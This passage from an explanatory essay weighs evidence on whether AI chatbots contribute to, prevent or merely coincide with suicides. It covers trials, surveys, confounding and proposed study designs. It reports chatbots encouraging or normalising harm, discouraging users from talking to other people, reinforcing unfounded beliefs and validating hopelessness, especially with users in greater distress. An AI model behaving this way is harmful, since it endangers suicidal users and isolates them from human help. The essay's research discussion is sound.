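A later trial has similar limits. *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* (Shoshani, 2026) found that anxiety and depression improved among distressed university students who used a chatbot from Kai.ai. Among those who began with clinical anxiety, 58% of the chatbot group no longer had it at the end, compared with 14% in group therapy and 10% of controls, according to HCPLive's *Conversational AI Anxiety Matches Group Therapy Outcomes*. Shoshani is Kai.ai's chief psychologist, and the company keeps a human team on call at all hours.

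Less depression should mean fewer suicides in the long run, but neither trial was large enough to show a difference in suicides, and improvement in people who are not in crisis is weak evidence that chatbots help people who are. Digital therapy trials often exclude suicidal people. Jaroszewski, Arcese and colleagues (2026), in *Exclusion of Participants with Suicidal Thoughts and Behaviors*, reviewed two decades of this practice and proposed guidelines for including them safely. HealthDay's *Suicide Specific Therapy App Effectively Cuts Suicidal Behavior in High Risk Inpatients* describes a trial that did include them, which tested a therapy app, not a chatbot, in hospital patients at high risk. Among patients who had attempted suicide before, the rate of further attempts was 14% lower for each module they completed. The app's maker paid for the trial, and patients who were already recovering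 may have found it easier to finish the modules.

### How a chatbot might keep someone alive

The simplest explanation is that a chatbot is available when nobody else is. Therabot's users used it more in the middle of the night. A conversation at that hour could help someone through the worst of a crisis or, like the stories behind the Papageno effect, remind them that people do get through it.

Fear of other people's reactions may matter more than the time of day. In one study that Freedenthal cites, about half of the people who died by suicide had denied having suicidal thoughts within a week of their death. She suspects that people are more open with chatbots, although nobody has established that. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 202 American adults about why they had turned to AI for emotional support instead of a person.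 All had recently had mental health problems, and just over half had thought about suicide or wished they were dead in the past year. The most common reason was not wanting to burden or worry someone (62%), followed by fear of judgement or misunderstanding (53%). Only 31% said they could not afford professional help, and 71% were already in therapy or on medication.

A fifth were afraid of what might happen if they told a professional. One participant, who cared for her husband with Alzheimer's disease, said nobody could watch him if she went into hospital. For someone in her position, a chatbot may be the only option that seems safe, even if therapists are available.

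The same survey has the most direct recent evidence of protection. Of the 107 participants who said staying safe from suicidal or self-harm urges was very or extremely important to them, 65 said AI helped with this often or almost every time. Participants whose chatbot had helped them organise their thoughts were more likely to say they had delayed acting on such urges. As with the Replika students, these are people's own judgements, and the survey had no comparison group.

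A chatbot could also lead people to human help, but the usual suggestion to seek professional or crisis support may not work. Nearly nine in ten participants in Varadarajan and colleagues' study had received that suggestion, and almost all of those approved of it, but the researchers found no detectable link between such suggestions and contacting a professional. Participants who had more often received a suggestion to talk to a friend, relative or peer were more likely to have contacted someone they trusted, with odds about twice as high for each step up the frequency scale. People with supportive friends may get that suggestion more often, so it would take an experiment to tell whether the advice itself makes a difference.

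### Who bears the costs

Three-quarters of the participants said their conversations were helpful or relieving often or very often, and 3% said they were harmful that often. People with suicidal thoughts in the past year reported similar benefits to those without, but they also reported more harmful chatbot behaviour and more reliance on AI. Both differences were moderate, at about half a standard deviation.

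The researchers counted a chatbot's behaviour as harmful if it encouraged or normalised something harmful, discouraged the user from talking to other people, or reinforced an unfounded belief. Among participants without active suicidal thoughts, 44% had encountered at least one of these behaviours, compared with 67% of those with active thoughts and 90% of the 21 who had spent time in a psychiatric hospital that year. Heavier use does not explain the pattern, because exposure was unrelated to how often people used AI. Chatbots may respond worse to people in greater distress, or those people may raise more dangerous subjects or remember the replies differently. Whatever the reason, the average user's good experience is a poor guide to how safe a chatbot is for someone who is suicidal.

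Feeling helped by a chatbot could do harm if it delays treatment. Varadarajan and colleagues suggest that a person who keeps taking their distress to a chatbot has fewer chances to learn that friends would respond with care. They cite experiments in which people underestimated how willing others were to help, though none of these involved a suicidal crisis. In their survey, 16% of respondents said AI was their only support, and 70% of that group reported suicidal thoughts in the past year. The survey could not show whether AI had replaced other support or filled a gap. Of the thirty Replika students, about eleven said the app had encouraged their relationships with people, four said it had displaced them, and the rest did not say.

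*Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* (2026), which surveyed students three times, found that feeling supported by a chatbot predicted less loneliness later through one path and more through another, in which students became more anxious around people. Support from real people strengthened the good effect and weakened the bad one. If suicidal users respond the same way, chatbots may do least for people who have nobody else, and the case for prevention depends most on those people.

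### Freedenthal's position

Freedenthal says the number of people who discuss suicide with chatbots both horrifies her and gives her hope. She would rather they talked to ChatGPT than to nobody, but only if its developers can train it not to encourage or assist suicide. She wants suicidal people to talk to a human as well. Like Morrin and colleagues, she worries about chatbots that refuse to discuss suicide, because someone who has finally found the courage to mention it could feel rejected. Allen Frances, by contrast, thinks suicidal people should not use chatbots at all.

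She also wants researchers to compare chatbots with human helpers instead of with perfection. About one in ten Americans who die by suicide saw a mental health professional in the week before their death, according to a study she cites, yet few people would conclude that therapy doesn't prevent suicides. The comparison is fair, but therapy has been tested in decades of trials, and therapists have a duty to act when a patient is in danger.

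Her main proposal is that AI companies hire mental health professionals who could take over when a user intends to act on suicidal thoughts soon. Glasner, Michero and Stewart (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*, aimed to implement such a procedure in a mental health chatbot. But some users confide in a chatbot because no human will step in. When Varadarajan and colleagues asked participants to rank six possible replies to someone who says they are thinking of killing themselves, 22% put an immediate connection to a human first and 25% put it last. Participants with recent suicidal thoughts liked replies that offered crisis resources or a handover less than the other participants did. One of the readers Freedenthal quotes, who says ChatGPT saved her life after her partner's suicide, valued being able to say she was suicidal without anyone calling the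 police.

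## The case that chatbots only accompany suicides, and how to test it

People who think chatbots merely accompany suicides start from the number of users. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users, most of whom presumably use ChatGPT. WHO's *Suicide data* estimates that 727,000 people worldwide died by suicide in 2021, or about 9 in every 100,000. If OpenAI's users die by suicide at the same rate, about 2,100 of them do so every week even if ChatGPT has no effect on anyone. Some of those people will have told ChatGPT how they felt, and relatives will find some of the conversations.

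The same calculation shows how easily a real effect could go unnoticed. If ChatGPT raised or lowered its users' suicide rate by 1%, about 21 more or fewer of them would die each week, or over 1,000 a year. Nobody knows the expected number that precisely. WHO has to model the figures for 97 countries, which account for about 61% of the world's suicides. OpenAI's users also aren't representative of the world's population. IASP's *New WHO Suicide Data Reaffirms Urgent Need for Global Prevention Efforts* (2025) gives a rate of 12.3 per 100,000 for men and 5.6 for women. If 60% of users were men instead of 50%, the expected number of deaths would rise by about 150 a week, seven times the change from a 1% effect.

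### What OpenAI's numbers show

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar estimate in a September 2025 interview. *I haven’t had a good night of sleep since ChatGPT launched* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that he took 15,000 suicides a week worldwide, assumed that 10% of those people used ChatGPT, and concluded that about 1,500 a week may have talked to it and still died. "We probably didn't save their lives," he said. But the 10% covers people who use ChatGPT for any purpose, so the 1,500 would include people who only used it for tasks such as finding recipes. The figure also leaves out anyone ChatGPT kept alive.

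A month later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With about 850 million weekly users at the end of 2025, that is nearly 1.3 million people a week. At the world suicide rate, about 1,500 of the 850 million would die by suicide in an average week. Even if all 1,500 had such conversations, more than 800 people who had them would survive the week for each one who died.

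OpenAI warns that its system has to accept some false alarms to catch enough real cases, and that small changes in method could alter the figure considerably. The system also can't count people who never mention their plans. Still, the 0.15% means that ChatGPT has a very large number of these conversations, so its replies matter if they have any effect. We can't tell from the figure whether they do, or whether suicidal thoughts are more common among users than among other people.

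Growth in use also makes it harder to interpret the rising number of reported cases. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that a count of incidents combines how many people use a product, how often it does harm per use and how readily people report the harm. ChatGPT grew from about 300 million weekly users in January 2025 to 850 million that December, so deaths that merely coincided with its use would have nearly tripled over the same months.

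Mengesha and colleagues tried to measure use separately from harm for American users of all the main chatbots. They estimate that conversations in which people sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. Conversations in which the chatbot encouraged such thoughts, or failed to discourage them, rose more slowly, from 2.4 million to 4 million, so on these figures chatbots became safer per conversation. The totals for these failures are probably much too high, though, because the researchers took their failure rates from test conversations that OpenAI had chosen for being difficult. OpenAI says these rates do not represent ordinary use.

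### How depression can make a harmless chatbot look deadly

Even if researchers had good records and found that people who confide in chatbots die by suicide more often than people who don't, the link could be due to confounding, in which a third factor affects both chatbot use and suicide. Depression, for example, makes suicide more likely and may also make people more likely to seek comfort from a chatbot.

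In a hypothetical population of a million people, 10% are depressed. Each year 100 in every 100,000 depressed people die by suicide, compared with 5 in every 100,000 of the rest. Half of the depressed people and a fifth of the others use chatbots for support, and the chatbots have no effect on anyone's risk of suicide.

| Group | People | Suicides in a year | Rate per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depressed, use chatbots | 50,000 | 50 | 100 |
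| Depressed, do not | 50,000 | 50 | 100 |
| Not depressed, use chatbots | 180,000 | 9 | 5 |
| Not depressed, do not | 720,000 | 36 | 5 |
| All users | 230,000 | 59 | 25.7 |
| All non-users | 770,000 | 86 | 11.2 |

Suppose chatbot users die by suicide at 2.3 times the rate of non-users, only because more of them are depressed. If researchers knew who was depressed, they could compare depressed users with depressed non-users, and the difference would disappear. But real depression varies in severity, and medical records miss much of it. If the most severely depressed people are also the most likely to confide in a chatbot, some of the difference would remain after the adjustment.

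Confounding can also hide a benefit. If chatbots prevented a fifth of the suicides among users in this example, users would still die by suicide at 1.8 times the rate of non-users. Researchers who ignored the confounding would then wrongly conclude that chatbots increased suicides.

### Which comes first, distress or the chatbot

Researchers can look for reverse causation, in which distress leads to chatbot use, by questioning the same people more than once. Nagata and colleagues describe a longitudinal study of Chinese adolescents in which anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worse mental health. The teenagers' wish to escape their feelings or find company accounted for part of the link. Surveys in the same review found that depressed students were more likely to use chatbots for companionship but no more likely to use them for learning,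 as one would expect if distress leads people to use chatbots.

The study of adolescents is the best evidence so far for the sceptical view, but it is about dependence rather than use. *Perceived artificial intelligence dependence and anxiety symptoms among university students* points out that one student may use AI heavily because it helps with studying, while another depends on its reassurance. The adolescent study's finding also did not concern suicide, and an average across many teenagers could hide serious harm to a few.

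*Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* reported a link between chatbot support and later anxiety around people, which points partly the other way. The link appeared in both intervals between the three surveys. The researchers also tried a stricter statistical model that separates lasting differences between students from changes within each student, but it failed to reach a solution. Without that model, the study can't rule out that students who are always more anxious simply lean on chatbots more.

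Randomised trials avoid the problem because they assign people to conditions by chance. In 2025 researchers from OpenAI and MIT ran a four-week trial in which they randomly assigned 981 people to a text or voice version of ChatGPT and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of research on chatbots as companions, describes the results as mixed, with more loneliness and reliance among some heavy or emotionally expressive users and short-term relief among others.

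The trial did not randomise how much people used the chatbot, so the finding about heavy users, which people often cite as evidence of harm, may reflect lonely people choosing to talk for longer. The trial also had no group without a chatbot; it compared kinds of chatbot and conversation. Suicidal thoughts were not among the outcomes.

A smaller experiment, with about 50 people, did include a comparison without a chatbot. *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions* compared regular friendly chats with an AI to keeping a journal. It found no significant difference in dependence, loneliness, anxiety or any other measure of wellbeing except self-esteem. This is mildly reassuring about ordinary users, but an experiment this small would almost certainly miss a harm that affects one person in a thousand.

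### Masnick's argument

The technology writer Mike Masnick argues in Techdirt's *Before We Blame AI For Suicide* that nobody understands suicide well enough to blame a chatbot for it. He draws on a *New York Times* article about psychiatrists who want a better way to recognise imminent danger. One of them, Igor Galynker, lost three patients to suicide in nearly 40 years, and none had told him they meant to harm themselves. The article also describes Marisa Russello, who went to the cinema one evening with no thought of suicide and attempted it that night. If her psychiatrist had asked about self-harm at their last session, she could truthfully have said she had no plan.

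Masnick reasons that if experts can't predict a suicide in a patient they know, lawyers and commentators can't know that a person would have lived without the chatbot. He adds that people in distress look for somewhere to talk, so many who die by suicide will have used a chatbot beforehand, just as others will have kept a diary. He concedes that a chatbot could make a crisis worse by validating someone's hopelessness.

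Masnick is right to distrust confident blame, but the same uncertainty counts against anyone who is sure the chatbot made no difference. A cause also doesn't have to make individual deaths predictable. Doctors can't tell which smokers will get lung cancer, yet they know smoking causes it. Russello survived an attempt that was interrupted, and her story may even weaken Masnick's case. If someone can go from an ordinary evening to an attempt within hours, what they read in those hours could matter a great deal.

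Like Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts, a history of mental illness doesn't rule out that a chatbot contributed to a suicide. If chatbots raised the risk of suicide by 10% among the million people above, but only for depressed users, five more people would die each year. The company could truthfully say that all five were depressed before they used the chatbot, but the chatbot would still have helped cause their deaths.

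### Following people through a crisis

Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues (2026), in *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, found no study that had tracked suicide risk in young chatbot users over time. The researchers work at Crisis Text Line, a US charity that counsels people by text message. They propose recruiting adolescents at high risk, for instance as they leave a psychiatric ward, and sending them short surveys several times a day. Each survey would ask about their mood, their suicidal thoughts and who they had turned to, such as a parent, a therapist or a chatbot.

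With enough surveys, researchers could see whether a teenager's suicidal thoughts tend to grow or fade in the hours after talking to a chatbot. They would compare each teenager with themselves at other times, so lasting differences between people, such as a family history of depression, could not explain the pattern. But an argument with a parent could still lead a teenager to talk to a chatbot and also deepen their despair that evening, so the surveys would need to ask about such events too.

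Zuromski and colleagues also want to read the conversations. Participants could download and share their transcripts, or talk to a chatbot that the researchers host. The hosted chatbot would store every conversation automatically, but people may confide less in an unfamiliar app that they know researchers are monitoring. Researchers would also have to decide what to do when a transcript shows that a participant intends to die. They would have to step in if a child were in danger, but each intervention would change the outcome they were trying to measure.

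A study of a few hundred teenagers would include many episodes of suicidal thinking, some attempts and probably no deaths. To study attempts, researchers could ask survivors for their chat records and compare the day before the attempt with, say, the same day a week earlier. Researchers used this design in the 1990s to link drivers' phone calls to car crashes. It works less well for chatbots, because a crisis can prompt someone to open the app, whereas an impending crash does not prompt a phone call. Heavier use before an attempt would therefore be weak evidence that the chatbot contributed to it. Researchers would learn more by comparing the chatbot's replies before the attempt with its replies on earlier days when the same person was similarly distressed.

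### Comparing people who died with people who lived

To study deaths, researchers could begin with every suicide in a region over several years, whether or not anyone suspected a chatbot. This would avoid the selection bias in lawsuits and in the news articles that Chung and colleagues collected. They would match each person who died with several living people of the same age, sex and psychiatric history, ideally people who had told a chatbot about equally serious suicidal thoughts. To compare the chat logs, raters who did not know who had died could judge whether the chatbot had agreed that the situation was hopeless, encouraged secrecy or urged the person to call someone.

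If harmful replies were much more common among those who died, that would be considerably stronger evidence than any single transcript. It would not be conclusive, because people closer to death may write things that draw worse replies from a chatbot. Consent is also a problem, because relatives would have to agree on behalf of the dead, and living people who agree to share their most private conversations may differ from those who refuse.

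Linking company records to death certificates would avoid much of this selection. The company could send identifying details to a trusted third party, which would match them to a national register of deaths and return only anonymous data. Researchers could then calculate how often users died after different kinds of conversation. The matching would be imperfect, because people share accounts and sign up under false names. Confounding would also remain, because the records would not show why some people confided in a chatbot and others did not.

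### Changing the chatbot for some users first

A company can largely remove confounding by randomly choosing which users get a new safeguard first. Suppose half get it in March and the other half in June. Depressed people would be about equally common in both halves, so if the number of deaths between March and June differed between the halves by more than chance could explain, the safeguard would be the cause. The study would measure only the effect of the safeguard, not the effect of having a chatbot at all.

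There is enough uncertainty to justify such a trial. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots in September 2026. The simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts and then turned down each suggestion of outside help, up to ten times. Every chatbot suggested help at first. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped recommending it at the first refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash nearly always continued through all ten. But Claude models kept asking about the user's safety, and Gemini 3.7 Flash rarely asked once the subject had changed.

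Newer chatbot versions gave up sooner than older ones in all five product lines where Nepal and colleagues could compare them. The researchers could not say why, or which approach does more good, because the chatbots were not talking to real people. So a company that randomly varied how long its chatbot persisted would not knowingly be giving anyone worse care. Withholding a safeguard already supported by good evidence would be much harder to defend.

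### How large a study would have to be

Suicide is so rare that detecting even a large effect takes an enormous study. Suppose a safeguard cuts suicides by 10%, from 14.2 per 100,000 people a year, roughly the US rate, to 12.8. To have an 80% chance of detecting that fall at the usual level of statistical significance, researchers would need about 2,800 suicides across the two groups. They would have to follow about 10.5 million people in each group for a year to observe that many, whereas Therabot's trial had 210 participants in total.

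Mengesha and colleagues estimate that about 18% of ChatGPT's users are American, which would now be more than 200 million people. If OpenAI gave half of them a new safeguard and delayed it for the other half, it would have enough data in a little over five weeks, far sooner than any university could, provided that the effect appeared within that time.

A 10% fall among all users is an optimistic assumption, because most people never discuss suicide with a chatbot. If the users who do so account for a fifth of the deaths, and the safeguard prevents a tenth of their deaths, the overall fall is only 2%. Detecting it would take about 77,000 deaths, more than the United States records in a year. Randomising only users whose conversations show signs of danger would be more efficient. Researchers would still need about 2,800 deaths to detect a 10% fall, but from far fewer people. If such users died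 at a rate of 500 per 100,000 a year, a figure chosen only for illustration, about 300,000 in each group would be enough.

Counting attempts instead of deaths would shrink the study further. WHO says there may be more than 20 attempts for every adult suicide, so a trial that could record them all would need roughly a twentieth as many people. But hospitals record only some attempts, and a safeguard that reduces attempts might not reduce deaths as much.

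### Who holds the data

The companies hold nearly all the data these studies need. Zuromski and colleagues note that outsiders can't see how often users click on the crisis resources that a chatbot suggests. According to Mengesha and colleagues, as of May 2026 Google had published no figure for Gemini comparable to OpenAI's 0.15%. They add that the EU requires some companies to report serious incidents to the authorities but makes nobody responsible for collecting and publishing the reports. California's reporting law covers only catastrophes, security breaches and loss of control over AI systems.

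OpenAI also has a strong reason not to link its records to death certificates. If it found harm, the families suing it would ask for the results, and few people would believe a finding of benefit without an independent check. An outside body could run the analysis under rules fixed in advance, including one requiring it to publish whatever it found.

Users also have reasons to object. A database that connects names to conversations about suicide would interest insurers, employers and the police, and a leak could not be undone. Some users would stop confiding in chatbots if they learned that researchers might read what they wrote, probably starting with those who have the most to fear from disclosure.
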